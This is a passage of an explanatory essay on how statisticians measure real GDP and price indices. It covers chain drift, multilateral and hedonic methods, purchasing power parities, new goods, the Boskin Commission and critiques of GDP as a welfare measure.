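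The switch was controversial because it lowered reported growth for the 1990s, when many people believed high technology was transforming the economy. Critics also complained that BEA was fixing a technicality while it probably still underestimated growth within individual industries. Steindel replied that a routine move of the base year to 1992 would also have lowered the figures, and that BEA could hardly keep using 1987 prices just to report higher growth. He was right about the formula, but chaining doesn't address the complaint about individual industries, which concerns how statisticians measure new and better products.

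BEA now calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies these indices together. One advantage, according to its handbook chapter *Estimating Methods*, is that growth rates no longer depend on the choice of reference year (the year set to 100, currently 2017).

### Parts that don't add up

Real consumption, real investment and the other components add up exactly to real GDP when they are all measured in the prices of a fixed base year, but not when they are chained. BEA expresses chained GDP in dollars by applying its chained growth rates to its nominal value in the reference year, and does the same separately for each component.

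Suppose we do this for the potato chip economy, with 1977 as the reference year. Total output was $30,000 in 1977 and grew by 108%, so in 1992 it is about $62,000 in "chained 1977 dollars". Computer output was $10,000 and grew eightfold, so it is $80,000, which is more than the total for the whole economy.

Both figures are correct, but they can't be subtracted from each other or used to calculate a share. Whelan wrote his guide because economists kept doing both. Real US GDP grew 3.8% a year over 1996–98. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP gives growth of only 2.1% for the rest of the economy, so computers seem to have added 1.7 percentage points. The correct method is to build a new chained index without computers. That index grew 3.2%, so computers added 0.6 points.

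Shares calculated from real values go wrong in the same way. If we divide real investment in information-processing equipment by real investment in all equipment, the ratio rises from 7% in 1970 to 50% in 1998. But the share of actual spending rose only from 22% to 34%.

The discrepancy between chained-dollar GDP and the sum of its components grows with distance from the reference year. Landefeld and Parker break down the expansion of 1954–57 into its components in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*. The components leave 8.4% of the growth unaccounted for in chained 1992 dollars, but only 0.1% when the reference period is late 1955. BEA prints the discrepancy as a "residual" line in its tables and publishes separate figures for each component's contribution to growth, which do add up.

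This drawback seems acceptable. People can use shares of actual spending to see where the money goes, and the published contributions to see what drove growth. But a chained level, such as "$20 trillion in chained 2017 dollars", is the 2017 figure with yearly growth rates applied to it, not what the output would have cost in 2017.

### How a sale can lower an index for good

Chaining works well when prices and quantities follow a trend, as they mostly do from year to year. It can give badly wrong results when they swing back and forth. Suppose a shop sells two goods, A and B, for $1 each, and customers buy 10 of each a week. B's price and sales never change. In week 2 the shop sells A at half price, and customers stock up and buy 40. In week 3 the price is back at $1, but customers still have plenty at home and buy only 2. In week 4 they buy 10 again.

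| Week | Price of A | A bought | Fisher index from the week before | Chained index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 10 | | 1.000 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 40 | √(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.671 | 0.671 |
| 3 | $1.00 | 2 | √(1.67 × 1.09) = 1.348 | 0.905 |
| 4 | $1.00 | 10 | 1 | 0.905 |

All prices and quantities in week 4 are the same as in week 1, yet the chained index has fallen 9.5%, a discrepancy called chain drift. If the shop held the same sale ten times, the index would end at 0.37, even though no price had fallen permanently.

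The index gives the price cut more weight than the price rise, because customers are buying a lot of A when it becomes cheaper and very little when its price goes back up. Purchases recover in week 4, but no price changes that week, so the index stays the same. If customers had gone straight back to buying 10 in week 3, the second link would have exactly reversed the first.

Drift can also go upwards. If customers react a week late to both the start and the end of a sale, the index can end above 1. For example, if they buy 10 in the first week of a two-week sale, 20 in the second, 20 in the week after it and then 10 again, the chained Fisher index ends at 1.125.

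Price statisticians began to meet this problem often when they got scanner data, the records of every sale at supermarket checkouts. *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes* (Ivancic, Diewert and Fox, 2009) covers 19 product categories over 65 weeks in more than 100 stores in an Australian city. For toilet paper, the chained Fisher index rose 0.43% over the period with quarterly links, but fell 1.39% with monthly links and 20.14% with weekly links. The weekly chained Laspeyres index rose by an absurd 11,855%.

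Using weekly instead of quarterly data made the index less accurate, because weekly figures show every discount while quarterly figures average most of them out. Ivancic and colleagues still found drift in some categories with quarterly links. The 2011 version of *Scanner data, time aggregation and the construction of price indexes* concludes that traditional index theory appears to break down with weekly data, even for superlative indices.

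A fixed base avoids drift because it compares week 4 directly with week 1. But supermarkets introduce thousands of new products every year, so after a while few products are left to compare.

### Comparing every week with every other

Multilateral methods use data from many periods at once. The best known is GEKS, named after Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc, who developed it for comparing countries. Krsinich and de Haan (2012) credit Ivancic and her co-authors with adapting it to comparisons over time.

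GEKS takes every possible route from one period to another through a single intermediate period and averages the results. If F(a, b) is the Fisher index from period a to period b, and there are T periods, the index from period 1 to period t is

[F(1, 1)F(1, t) × F(1, 2)F(2, t) × … × F(1, T)F(T, t)] to the power 1/T.

In the shop example, comparing week 1 with week 4 through any one of the four weeks gives exactly 1, so the GEKS index is 1 and has no drift. The chained index drifted because it went through week 2 and then week 3.

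The time-product-dummy method uses a regression instead. It assumes that the logarithm of each price is the sum of a number for the product, a number for the period and a random error:

ln p(i, t) = π(i) + η(t) + error.

The estimates of η(t) give the price index. A statistician normally weights the observations by their share of spending. The method easily handles products that enter or leave the market, because each product needs to be on sale in only some of the periods. It also produces standard errors, which GEKS doesn't. When Ivancic and colleagues tried both methods on toilet paper and butter, the results were close.

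| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Fisher, always from week 1 | 1 | 0.671 | 1 | 1 |
| Chained Fisher | 1 | 0.671 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| GEKS | 1 | 0.688 | 0.975 | 1 |
| Time-product-dummy, weighted | 1 | 0.649 | 0.942 | 1 |

Both multilateral methods return to 1, but their week 3 figures are odd. GEKS shows a fall of 2.5% in week 3, even though every price is the same as in week 1. GEKS restores the circularity that Fisher's formula lacks, but it makes the comparison of two weeks depend on what happened in other weeks. This fault is small compared with a permanent fall of 9.5%, but it shows that the tests still conflict.

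### Adding a month without revising the past

The dependence on other weeks also creates a practical problem, because every new period changes all the old results. GEKS applied to the first three weeks gives 0.694 for week 2 and 0.967 for week 3. Adding the fourth week's data changes these to 0.688 and 0.975.

BEA can accept this because it already revises GDP regularly. But a consumer price index traditionally stays as first published, and many pensions and wage agreements depend on it. Ivancic and colleagues therefore proposed a rolling window. The statistical office applies GEKS to the latest 13 months, which is just long enough to compare a month with the same month a year earlier, so that strongly seasonal goods have a match. It uses only the resulting change between the last two months and multiplies the published index by it. The following month, it drops the oldest month, adds the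 newest and repeats the calculation.

With a three-week window, the shop's published index for week 3 is 0.967. The next window covers weeks 2 to 4 and shows a rise of 3.4% from week 3 to week 4, which brings the published index back to 1.000.

This was partly luck, because if the office had kept all four weeks in the second window, the last change would have been 2.5% and the published index would have ended at 0.992. The links now come from different windows, so the published series is again a chain and can drift. Offices can also join the windows at an earlier month that both share, or average over all the shared months, and each choice can give a slightly different series.

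In the Australian data, the rolling index differed from the full GEKS index by at most 0.16% after 15 months. That is encouraging, but a 13-month window needs only two splices to cover 15 months, so the test provides little evidence about drift over a decade.

Statistical offices adopted these methods fairly quickly. Diewert and Fox (2017) report in *Substitution Bias in Multilateral Methods for CPI Construction using Scanner Data* that the Netherlands and New Zealand already used multilateral methods for parts of their consumer price indices, Australia planned to, and many other countries were experimenting with them.

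### Rice and teff

The same problem is worse when comparing countries, because they have no natural order in which each resembles the next. To compare living standards in China and the United States, economists use purchasing power parities, which show how much of one currency buys as much as one unit of another. The International Comparison Program (ICP), managed by the World Bank, collects prices in many countries to calculate them.

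Deaton and Heston (2010), in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*, consider a Thai farm labourer who lives on rice and an Ethiopian one who lives on the grain teff. Teff isn't sold in Thailand and rice is hard to find in Ethiopia, so no price comparison between the two diets is possible, even with better data.

The ICP can still produce a figure if a third country sells both rice and teff, by using that country's prices to link the two grains. This is the regression method from the previous pages, applied to countries instead of weeks, though economists used it for countries first. Deaton and Heston call it a solution to "a problem that ought not to have one", since the result depends entirely on a country that neither labourer lives in.

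The formulas can give very different results when the two economies being compared are unlike. In the 2005 data, the Laspeyres price index for Canada relative to the United States is 6% higher than the Paasche index. For China the gap is 66%, and for Tajikistan the Laspeyres index is 9.6 times the Paasche index. It is hard to say what a Fisher index means for Tajikistan.

Comparisons between countries can also produce parts that don't add up to the total. The Geary-Khamis method avoids this by valuing every country's output at a single set of world prices. But those prices resemble the prices of fairly rich countries, where haircuts and restaurant meals are expensive. Valuing Indian haircuts at something like Italian prices makes India look richer than it is. Deaton and Heston therefore prefer GEKS for measuring poverty, even though its components don't add up.

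The 2005 round showed how much new links can change the results. The 2007 edition of the World Bank's *World Development Indicators* put China's GDP per person in 2005 at $6,757. The 2008 edition, which used the new prices, put it at $4,088 for the same year, a cut of about 40%. India's figure fell from $3,452 to $2,222. Deaton also reports in *Reshaping the World* that the average gap in GDP per person between two randomly chosen countries widened by about 5%.

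This is partly because the older Chinese figure was extrapolated from earlier rounds. Critics had also complained that those rounds compared poor-quality goods in poor countries with better ones in rich countries, which made poor countries look cheaper, and so richer, than they were. The 2005 round used much stricter product descriptions.

But strict descriptions can cause the opposite error. The ICP calculated results for each region separately, then linked the regions through a "ring" of 18 countries that all priced the same list of more than 1,000 items. In Cameroon, the list included certified Bordeaux wine and Heineken beer. Such goods may be sold only in a few expensive shops, and the ICP had no spending weights at this level of detail to account for how few people buy them. If wheat costs four times as much as rice in a country where almost everyone eats rice, an unweighted geometric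 average of the two prices makes grain look twice as expensive as it is for most people.

Politics also limited the calculation. The regions took part on condition that the global results would not change their own, partly because the European Union uses its regional figures to distribute funds. This condition is much like a statistical office's refusal to revise old months, and it too has a drawback. When Deaton and Heston recalculated everything in one step without the condition, China's real GDP came out 6.6% higher.

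Later rounds replaced the ring with a method that, according to the economic commentary site MacroScan, links regions using the prices of global items collected in all of them. The 2011 round raised China's GDP compared with what economists had extrapolated from 2005, and the 2017 round lowered it again. China's position relative to the United States changed because the ICP collected new prices and linked the regions differently. The extrapolations already included China's own growth statistics, so those statistics can't explain the revisions.

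## How do statisticians allow for better and new products?

Each link in a chained index compares the price of the same product at two dates, but products such as computers change often. Suppose a shop sells two computers in year one, one of speed 1 for $100 and one of speed 2 for $150. By year two it has replaced them with new models, one of speed 2 for $100 and one of speed 4 for $150. No model is on sale in both years, and the average price stays at $125 even though a computer of speed 2 now costs a third less.

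### Replacing a model that has gone

A matched-model index follows only products on sale in both periods, so it gives no figure for a shop that has replaced all its products. Usually some models stay on sale, and when one disappears, the price collector picks a replacement. The statistical office then has to decide how much of the price difference is due to quality.

When a new model replaces an old one, a statistical agency can ignore quality and count the whole difference in price as a price change, or drop the product and assume that its price moved like those of similar products. A third method, overlap pricing, uses a month when both models are sold. The agency measures the old model's price change up to that month and the new model's price change after it, without comparing the two directly. This assumes that the gap in price between the models equals the gap in quality. If the old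 speed 2 computer and the new speed 4 computer both cost $150 in that month, the agency would value the extra speed at nothing.

Buyers' choices can show when it is wrong to assume that the price difference between an old and a new model equals the difference in quality. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a review of the US consumer price index (CPI) for the Senate Finance Committee, reasons that if a new model costs more than the old one and still gains market share, it must be better by more than the difference in price. Griliches (1961) gives an example in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*. In 1956 the CPI switched from six-cylinder cars to cars with V-8 engines, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) linked the two without letting the index rise or fall. A V-8 cost about 5% more, but at 1950 prices for horsepower it was 15% "more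 car". V-8s quickly came to dominate the market, which suggests that buyers noticed the improvement was worth more than the extra price.

The office can also make an explicit adjustment, usually by asking the manufacturer what an improvement cost and subtracting that from the new price. This works for a feature with its own price, such as a $200 automatic transmission. It misses improvements that cost nothing, and it requires awkward decisions about what counts as quality. BLS treated anti-pollution equipment on cars as an improvement. The Boskin Commission thought it was more like a tax, since the driver pays for it and everyone gets the cleaner air. On that view, the CPI had understated the rise in new car prices by 0.94% a year between 1947 and 1983.

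### A price for speed

A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how prices depend on a product's characteristics. For the four computers, we can write

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × D,

where D is 0 in year one and 1 in year two. In both years, doubling the speed raises the price by half, so b is 0.585. The coefficient d is −0.405, which means that a computer of any given speed costs a third less in year two. Economists call this the time-dummy method, because D is a "dummy" variable for the period.

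The imputation method uses a separate regression for each year to fill in missing prices. The year two regression puts a speed 1 computer at $67, down from $100, and a speed 2 computer at $100, down from $150, so both have again fallen by a third.

The answers agree so closely because the logarithmic form happens to suit these prices, but straight lines fit them equally well. With straight lines, each unit of speed adds $50 to the price in year one and $25 in year two, and a speed 1 computer would cost $75 in year two. The two old computers together then become 30% cheaper, while the two new ones cost 37.5% less than they would have in year one. Only the fall for speed 2 is the same under both forms, because the shop sold that speed in both years.

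Griliches tried the method on American four-door sedans from 1937, 1950 and 1954–60, with between 50 and 103 models a year. He regressed the logarithm of the list price on horsepower, weight, length and features such as power steering, and these usually explained about 90% of the variation. The average list price rose 18.7% between 1954 and 1960, but only 2.3% with quality held constant, which he couldn't distinguish from no change.

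Over longer periods, the result depended heavily on which year's regression he used. Ten extra horsepower went with an 8.7% higher price in 1937 but a 1.2% higher price in 1960. Quality explained about three-quarters of the rise in the CPI for cars between 1937 and 1960 if he valued it at early prices, and about a third if he valued it at late prices. Laspeyres and Paasche indices differ for the same reason, although their weights apply to whole goods rather than to features such as horsepower and length.

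BEA also used hedonic methods to adjust for quality changes in computers. Without this adjustment, the choice of base year for real GDP would have mattered far less, but the accounts would also have left out most of the growth in computing power.

### What a hedonic index can guarantee

The coefficients of these regressions are often strange. Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, found that the estimated effect of processor speed on the price of a personal computer changed sign from one year to the next. He argues that a price covers the cost of production plus a profit margin that depends on competition. When a faster chip comes out, the margin on the previous leader shrinks, so the coefficient on speed changes. The coefficient therefore need not equal what buyers would pay for a little more speed.

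Suppose someone bought a speed 2 computer for $150 and can now buy the same speed for $100. Pakes argues that this person would be no worse off with $50 less to spend, because they could still buy the same speed, and they might prefer something else now on sale. The cost of keeping them as well off as before has therefore fallen by at least a third. Konüs used the same argument, applied to products instead of characteristics, to show that the Laspeyres index is an upper limit on the change in the cost of living.

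The guarantee holds only if the old combination of characteristics is still on sale, and the buyer of the speed 1 computer can't get one for $67. Where everybody prefers more of a characteristic, Pakes suggests using the price of an available product that is at least as good, which here is the speed 2 computer at $100. The speed 1 buyer gets twice the speed for the same money, but we can't be sure that the cost of matching their old computer has fallen. The two old computers cost $250 together, and $200 is now enough to replace them with computers at least as good, so the guaranteed fall is 20%.

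Pakes compared the methods on personal computers sold between 1995 and 1999. Only about 15% of models were still on sale a year later. Hedonic indices fell by about 16% a year, while matched-model indices rose or fell by less than 3%, depending on the formula. The models that leave the market are mostly those that newer ones have surpassed, and their prices would have fallen furthest. A matched-model index, which covers only models still on sale, therefore leaves out the largest price falls.

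Pakes's hedonic results barely changed when he dropped old computers whose characteristics were outside the range of the new ones, or when he added more characteristics. Expensive machines tend to be better in every respect, so an error in the memory coefficient tends to offset an error in the speed coefficient. Individual coefficients are much less reliable. When he used them to adjust replacements one at a time, as BLS did, the index swung from plus to minus a thousand percent or more. BLS avoided such results only by restricting its regressions.

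This answers the complaint about unstable coefficients well, but it counts against the time-dummy method, which forces them to stay the same. In 1998, when a new generation of processors took over the market, the time-dummy index fell 16% and the more flexible one fell 30%. Over the full four years, the average falls were much closer, at 14% and 16%. Gorajek (2021) defends the time-dummy method and considers this line of criticism flawed.

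### Which characteristics count?

A regression can adjust only for the characteristics it includes. Griliches imagined every carmaker switching to an aluminium alloy that halves the weight of cars. Because the regression uses weight as a rough measure of size, it would wrongly indicate that cars had become much worse. He thought this problem was manageable in practice because old and new designs usually sell alongside each other for years, which gives researchers time to notice the change.

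Something similar did happen to computer processors, and the official index didn't capture it. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) studied Intel's desktop chips from 2000 to 2013. Until about 2004, Intel raised performance largely by raising clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs per second. Then overheating became a problem, so Intel put several processing units on each chip instead, and performance kept rising after clock speed levelled off.

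The three economists measured performance directly, using scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that times chips on standard tasks. The score they used combines 12 tasks based on whole-number arithmetic, such as word processing, with 17 based on decimals, such as speech recognition. The table shows the average annual price change.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
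| Hedonic, with technical characteristics | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Hedonic, with SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |

If prices fell 42% a year, performance that cost $100 in 2009 cost about $11 in 2013, compared with $78 by the official index.

The official index went wrong because Intel changed how it set its list prices. Intel cut the list price of every chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about a fifth of those introduced in 2010–12. A matched-model index tracks the price of each chip over time, so it reflects these flat prices but not the fact that each new chip offers more for the money. The index based on technical characteristics has a different fault, which is that its measure of quality still closely follows clock speed, even though it includes other characteristics such as the number of processing units.

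SPEC replaced its set of tests in 2006. Byrne and colleagues ran a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years, used only one set of tests in each regression, and chained the results, so they did not have to convert old scores into new ones.

The 42% figure is uncertain because nobody outside Intel knows what large customers paid. The calculation uses only prices from each chip's first year, because later list prices may not reflect discounts or may apply to chips that hardly anyone was buying. Including all list prices gives a fall of 27% a year in 2009–13, which is still more than four times the official figure, so the main finding seems to hold.

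### Quality that buyers may not want

The CPI for computers fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, although few people in 2018 would have wanted a 2005 computer at any price. Conversable Economist objects that hedonic methods adjust for what firms produce without directly accounting for how much buyers value it. Buyers may value extra speed a lot up to a point and very little after that.

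A hedonic index values speed by how much more buyers pay for it. In the shop, average speed doubled, but the index counts this as only a 50% improvement because a machine twice as fast sells for only 50% more. If nobody cared about speed, fast machines would sell for the same price as slow ones and the index would show no gain.

Griliches also argued that if clothes with one union label sell for 5% more than unlabelled ones, and clothes with three labels sell for 15% more, he would estimate 10% for two labels, even if laboratory tests found no difference between the clothes. He was estimating only what such clothes would have sold for, not judging whether buyers would be right to pay that price. Anyone who doubts that prices reflect real value could have the same doubt about the price of an ordinary good such as bread.

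Prices can be a poor guide to usefulness. *Reassessing the U.S. Quality Adjustment to Computer Prices* argues that conventional hedonic methods may overstate the fall in computer prices if the aim is to measure what new machines can do for users with current software. It also cites economists who worry that these methods understate the fall because the regression leaves out some characteristics.

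### Goods that did not exist before

These methods don't work for an entirely new product, because it has no earlier version to compare it with. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed giving such a product an imaginary earlier price, called the reservation price, just high enough that nobody would have bought it. The launch then counts as a fall in price from the reservation price to the actual one.

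Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* applied the idea to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He estimated a reservation price of about twice the actual price, and concluded that the CPI for cereal might be about 25% too high because it ignored new brands. Allowing for how a firm with several brands sets its prices reduced the estimate to 20%.

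These are startling numbers for a new flavour of Cheerios, and they depend on demand at prices that no shop charged. Suppose a cereal costs $4 a box and sells 100 boxes, and that a 1% price rise reduces sales by 2%. If demand follows a straight line, sales reach zero at $6 and buyers gain $100 from the cereal being on sale. If instead every further 1% rise reduces the remaining sales by 2%, sales never reach zero and the gain is $400. Both curves fit equally well near $4. The method measures the right thing, but the result can depend more on the assumed curve than on the data.

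Some new goods provide an old service that we can measure directly. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, chose lighting because illumination is the same whether it comes from a candle or an electric bulb. He calculated the price of light itself and compared it with conventional price indices, which track the prices of the things people buy to produce it. The conventional indices overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, or between 3.5% and 4% a year.

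Light is an unusually favourable case, since physicists have a unit for it. Nobody has a unit for what a phone does.

### 1.1 points a year

The Boskin Commission estimated that the CPI as a whole overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Better and new products accounted for 0.6 points, substitution between goods for 0.4, and the shift to cheaper shops for 0.1. Almost a third of federal spending, mostly on pensions, rose automatically with the CPI, so by the Commission's figures an error of this size would add more than $1 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

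Some of the 0.6 points came from products that BLS added too late. Room air conditioners were common in 1951 but did not enter the index until 1964. Video recorders entered in 1987, after their price had fallen from $1,000 to $200.

Medical care contributed almost a third of the 0.6 points, although it made up only 7% of the index. In one study used as evidence, the cost of treating a heart attack, measured in the usual way, rose 3.3% a year between 1983 and 1994, but it fell 1.1% a year after an adjustment for how much longer patients lived.

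Other parts of the estimate were little more than guesses. The Commission asked how much people would pay to choose from the food in a modern supermarket instead of one from thirty years earlier, and suggested 10% for most groceries and 20% for fruit and vegetables. It had no study to support either number. The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought BLS already adjusted too much for quality, perhaps by as much as the Commission thought it adjusted too little.

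One can also check such estimates by projecting them back in time. An error of 1.1 points a year compounds to a factor of three over a century, so if the CPI had always been this inaccurate, Americans in the 1890s would have had a third of the real income that official figures imply. The Commission acknowledged that projecting a large bias back this far gives implausibly low living standards. It suggested that the older index may have understated rents, which would offset some of the error. The 1.1-point estimate is therefore more believable for 1996 than for the whole preceding century.

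BLS had made seven changes to its methods by June 1999, according to *Consumer Price Index* (2000), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress. Better formulas could deal with the 0.4 points from substitution, but not the 0.6 points from quality and new products, which statisticians have to work through one category at a time.

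## What do the critics of GDP show about when it can be trusted?

Even with a perfect price index for every product, GDP would leave out valuable things, and people would still treat this measure of output as a measure of welfare. More data can fill some of the gaps, and other measures can help with the confusion about welfare. A less familiar criticism is that "real output" may not be a definite amount once the economy changes enough, and neither remedy helps with that.

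### What GDP leaves out

Warnings about what national income figures omit are older than GDP. The economist Simon Kuznets led the work on the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), a report the US Senate requested during the Depression. Kuznets warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". Brynjolfsson (2025), in a talk called *GDP-B*, quotes this line with "GDP" inserted, as people often do now. Kuznets left housewives' work out of his figures. He also pointed out that they didn't show how income was distributed, or how hard and unpleasant it was to earn.

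GDP still leaves out unpaid work. As Trammell notes, cooking a meal adds to GDP in a restaurant but not at home. If two neighbours start paying each other $50 to cook the dinners they used to cook for themselves, GDP rises by $100 even though they eat no better. GDP also ignores the depletion of natural resources. When a country cuts down a forest, its GDP includes the timber it sells but doesn't subtract the lost forest.

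The 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts addresses some criticisms of GDP. It treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, which lowers net domestic product but not GDP. Housework and free digital services also stay outside GDP, though countries can publish separate accounts for them.

Free goods can even make GDP move the wrong way. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* explains that when apps such as WhatsApp replaced paid text messages, GDP fell by the lost revenue although people were better off. Similarly, suppose someone buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone every year, until a $300 phone with an equally good camera comes out. Their spending then falls by $200 a year, although they have the same services as before. A quality-adjusted price index can correct for this by treating the new phone as cheaper,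 but the United States began adjusting phone prices this way only in 2018.

### A month without Facebook

Quality adjustment doesn't help when a product has no price. In *GDP-B* (the B is for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose an extended measure that values free goods by how much money people would want for giving them up. In 2016 and 2017 they offered each of 2,885 American Facebook users a single amount between $1 and $1,000 to give it up for a month. They carried out the choices of one participant in 200 and checked that those who had taken the money stayed off Facebook, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year.

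A draft by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) shows how counting Facebook changes GDP growth. With 202 million American users, Facebook adds $102 billion to the 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. It adds nothing to 2003 GDP because it didn't exist yet. Adjusted with the official deflator, growth from 2003 to 2017 rises from 28.82% to 29.50%, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Another version of the calculation adds 0.11 points a year. It relies on a reservation price for Facebook, so it has the same weakness as Hausman's estimate for Cheerios. More than a fifth of users valued Facebook at over $1,000 a month, so the top of the demand curve is guesswork. Without the $1 and $1,000 offers, the reservation price is $2,152 a year and Facebook's contribution to welfare is $231 billion; with them, the figures are $8,126 and $1,013 billion.

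I would worry more about adding two different kinds of value.

 

GDP values bread at its price, although many buyers would have paid more for their first loaf. GDP-B adds the whole benefit of Facebook to GDP. On the same basis, running water should count for far more than people's water bills, and electricity and running water at home rank near the top in Brynjolfsson's later surveys. Even for video and audio streaming, people report $166 a month of benefit beyond the $31 they spend. His team is now valuing 264 conventional items as well, which would treat bread and Facebook alike. But the result would measure welfare and would no longer be a corrected measure of output.

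People's valuations aren't quite a measure of welfare either. Someone might want a lot of money to leave Facebook because all their friends are on it, and still prefer that nobody used it. Brynjolfsson also cites research that attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control.

Free content can also be valued without asking about its benefits. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, a paper by Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, treats it as barter, in which firms supply content in return for people's attention to advertising and marketing. Including free content in general adds 0.09 points a year to growth between 1995 and 2022, about as much as GDP-B adds for Facebook alone. The two methods measure different things, because advertisers pay for an audience regardless of how much it enjoys the content. For 2022–25 the barter method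 adds 0.22 points a year, and the paper considers AI the likely reason for the increase.

### Output and welfare

A complete account of what people consume wouldn't show how well they live. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) combines consumption with leisure, mortality and inequality. Jones and Klenow imagine a person who will live a random life in some country, without knowing whether it will be rich or poor, long or short. They then work out how much consumption in the United States would have to change to make a random American life equally attractive.

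Across countries, this welfare measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, but the typical gap between the two is about 35%. In 2005, France had 67% of American GDP per person but 92% of American welfare, because the French lived longer, worked less and had less inequality. Many developing countries, however, are further behind the United States in welfare than in income.

The correlation can be so high despite these gaps because incomes differ enormously between countries. The average American has tens of times the income of the average Malawian, so an error of 35% is far too small to change their order. But it is about as large as the income gap between France and the United States. GDP per person is therefore a good guide to whether Americans live better than Malawians, but not to whether they live better than the French.

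Jones and Klenow have to decide how much consumption a longer life or an extra hour of leisure is worth, and people can reasonably disagree about that. In its 2009 report, the commission that Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi led for the French government urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to well-being, but warned against combining everything into one number. A dial that combined a car's speed with the fuel left in its tank would be no use to the driver. Similarly, UN members agreed in 2024 to work on a small set of indicators to complement GDP.

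Defenders of GDP can accept nearly all of this. They can say that GDP was only ever meant to measure output, and that anyone interested in health or leisure should look at those directly. This is a good answer if real output is itself a definite amount.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell argues that it isn't. His essay starts from how real growth works over a short period. If we ignore saving, government and trade, it is the average growth rate of all the goods people consume, weighted by their shares of spending:

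g = Σ σᵢ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share. Chain-linking approximates this by updating the shares every year.

If everyone has the same homothetic preferences, these growth rates add up to the growth of a definite quantity. Otherwise the total can depend on the order in which changes happen. Suppose an abundance of good A raises the share of spending on good B, but not the other way round. Measured growth is then higher if A grows first, because B has a larger weight when it grows.

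Trammell's main example begins with an economy that produces only food, and its output grows 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets. Once performances reach a reasonable number, they grow 1% a year. Food output grows as before, so people have everything they would have had without the invention, and music too. Yet real GDP growth falls below 5% and gradually approaches 1%.

This happens because people can get only so much satisfaction from food, or from quartets. In one version of the example, once people have plenty of both, doubling the amount of food makes an extra unit worth only a quarter as much, so spending on food halves relative to spending on a good whose quantity hasn't changed. If food and quartets start with equal shares of spending, growth starts at 3%. After fifty years, food's share has fallen to about an eighth and growth to 1.5%.

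If the quartets then disappear, their quantity falls to zero, which lowers real GDP further. People now have the same food they would have had if nobody had ever invented quartets, but real GDP is lower than it would have been in that case, because it depends on how the economy changed along the way as well as on what it produces now.

GDP-B can't fix this, because it corrects for products that arrive at a price well below what people would have paid. In this example, quartets arrive at a price so high that people buy almost none, so GDP misses no hidden benefit from their launch. Trammell accepts that perfect surveys could solve the usual problem of new goods, and those of home production and free goods, if everyone had the same homothetic preferences. Without such preferences, even perfect surveys wouldn't help, because the quantity they are meant to measure doesn't exist.

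### Exploding productivity, steady growth

Trammell's most extreme example has an endless series of goods. Productivity in making each good rises faster and faster until, on a certain date, the good becomes free and people can have as much as they like. Good number 5 becomes free in year 5, good number 5.1 slightly later, and so on. As with food, there is a limit to how much satisfaction anyone can get from a single good.

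In the model, people at any moment spend all their money on goods that will become free within the next year. If a good has i years left until it becomes free, each person buys −ln(i) of it, and that quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i ln i). The good's weight in spending, scaled so that the average weight is 1, is −4i ln(i). The table gives some values.

| Years until the good is free | Quantity bought | Growth rate per year | Weight in spending | Weight × growth |
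|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

As a good gets closer to being free, its growth rate rises sharply, but its share of spending shrinks just fast enough to offset this, so real GDP grows at a constant 400% a year. The figure is so high only because of the unit of time. If each period in the model were a century instead of a year, growth would be a familiar 4% a year.

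Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can now open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they want, so in a sense its production has already exploded. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. He tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

The example shows that GDP growth can stay constant while productivity explodes for one good after another. It is less clear whether GDP misses an explosion in welfare. Total satisfaction in the model rises by the same amount every year, because the same number of goods becomes free each year. Satisfaction has no natural unit, so this doesn't prove that steady growth is the right description of welfare, but it isn't obviously wrong.

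### Two possible futures

Trammell argues that GDP seems useful despite its fragility because people have checked it against prosperity in only some kinds of comparison. At a given time, countries with higher GDP are nearly always better places to live. Within a country, years with higher GDP are usually better than other years in the same decade, and richer decades are usually better than poorer ones. These patterns don't show that, of two possible paths for technology, the one with faster GDP growth is better.

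He demonstrates this with a list of potential goods, in which food grows 5% a year, string quartets 2.5%, haircuts 1.67%, and the nth good (5/n)%. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. Long-run growth is 5% if they stop at food and 1% if they invent five goods, but everyone is better off with five. Across these possible futures, more prosperity always comes with lower growth.

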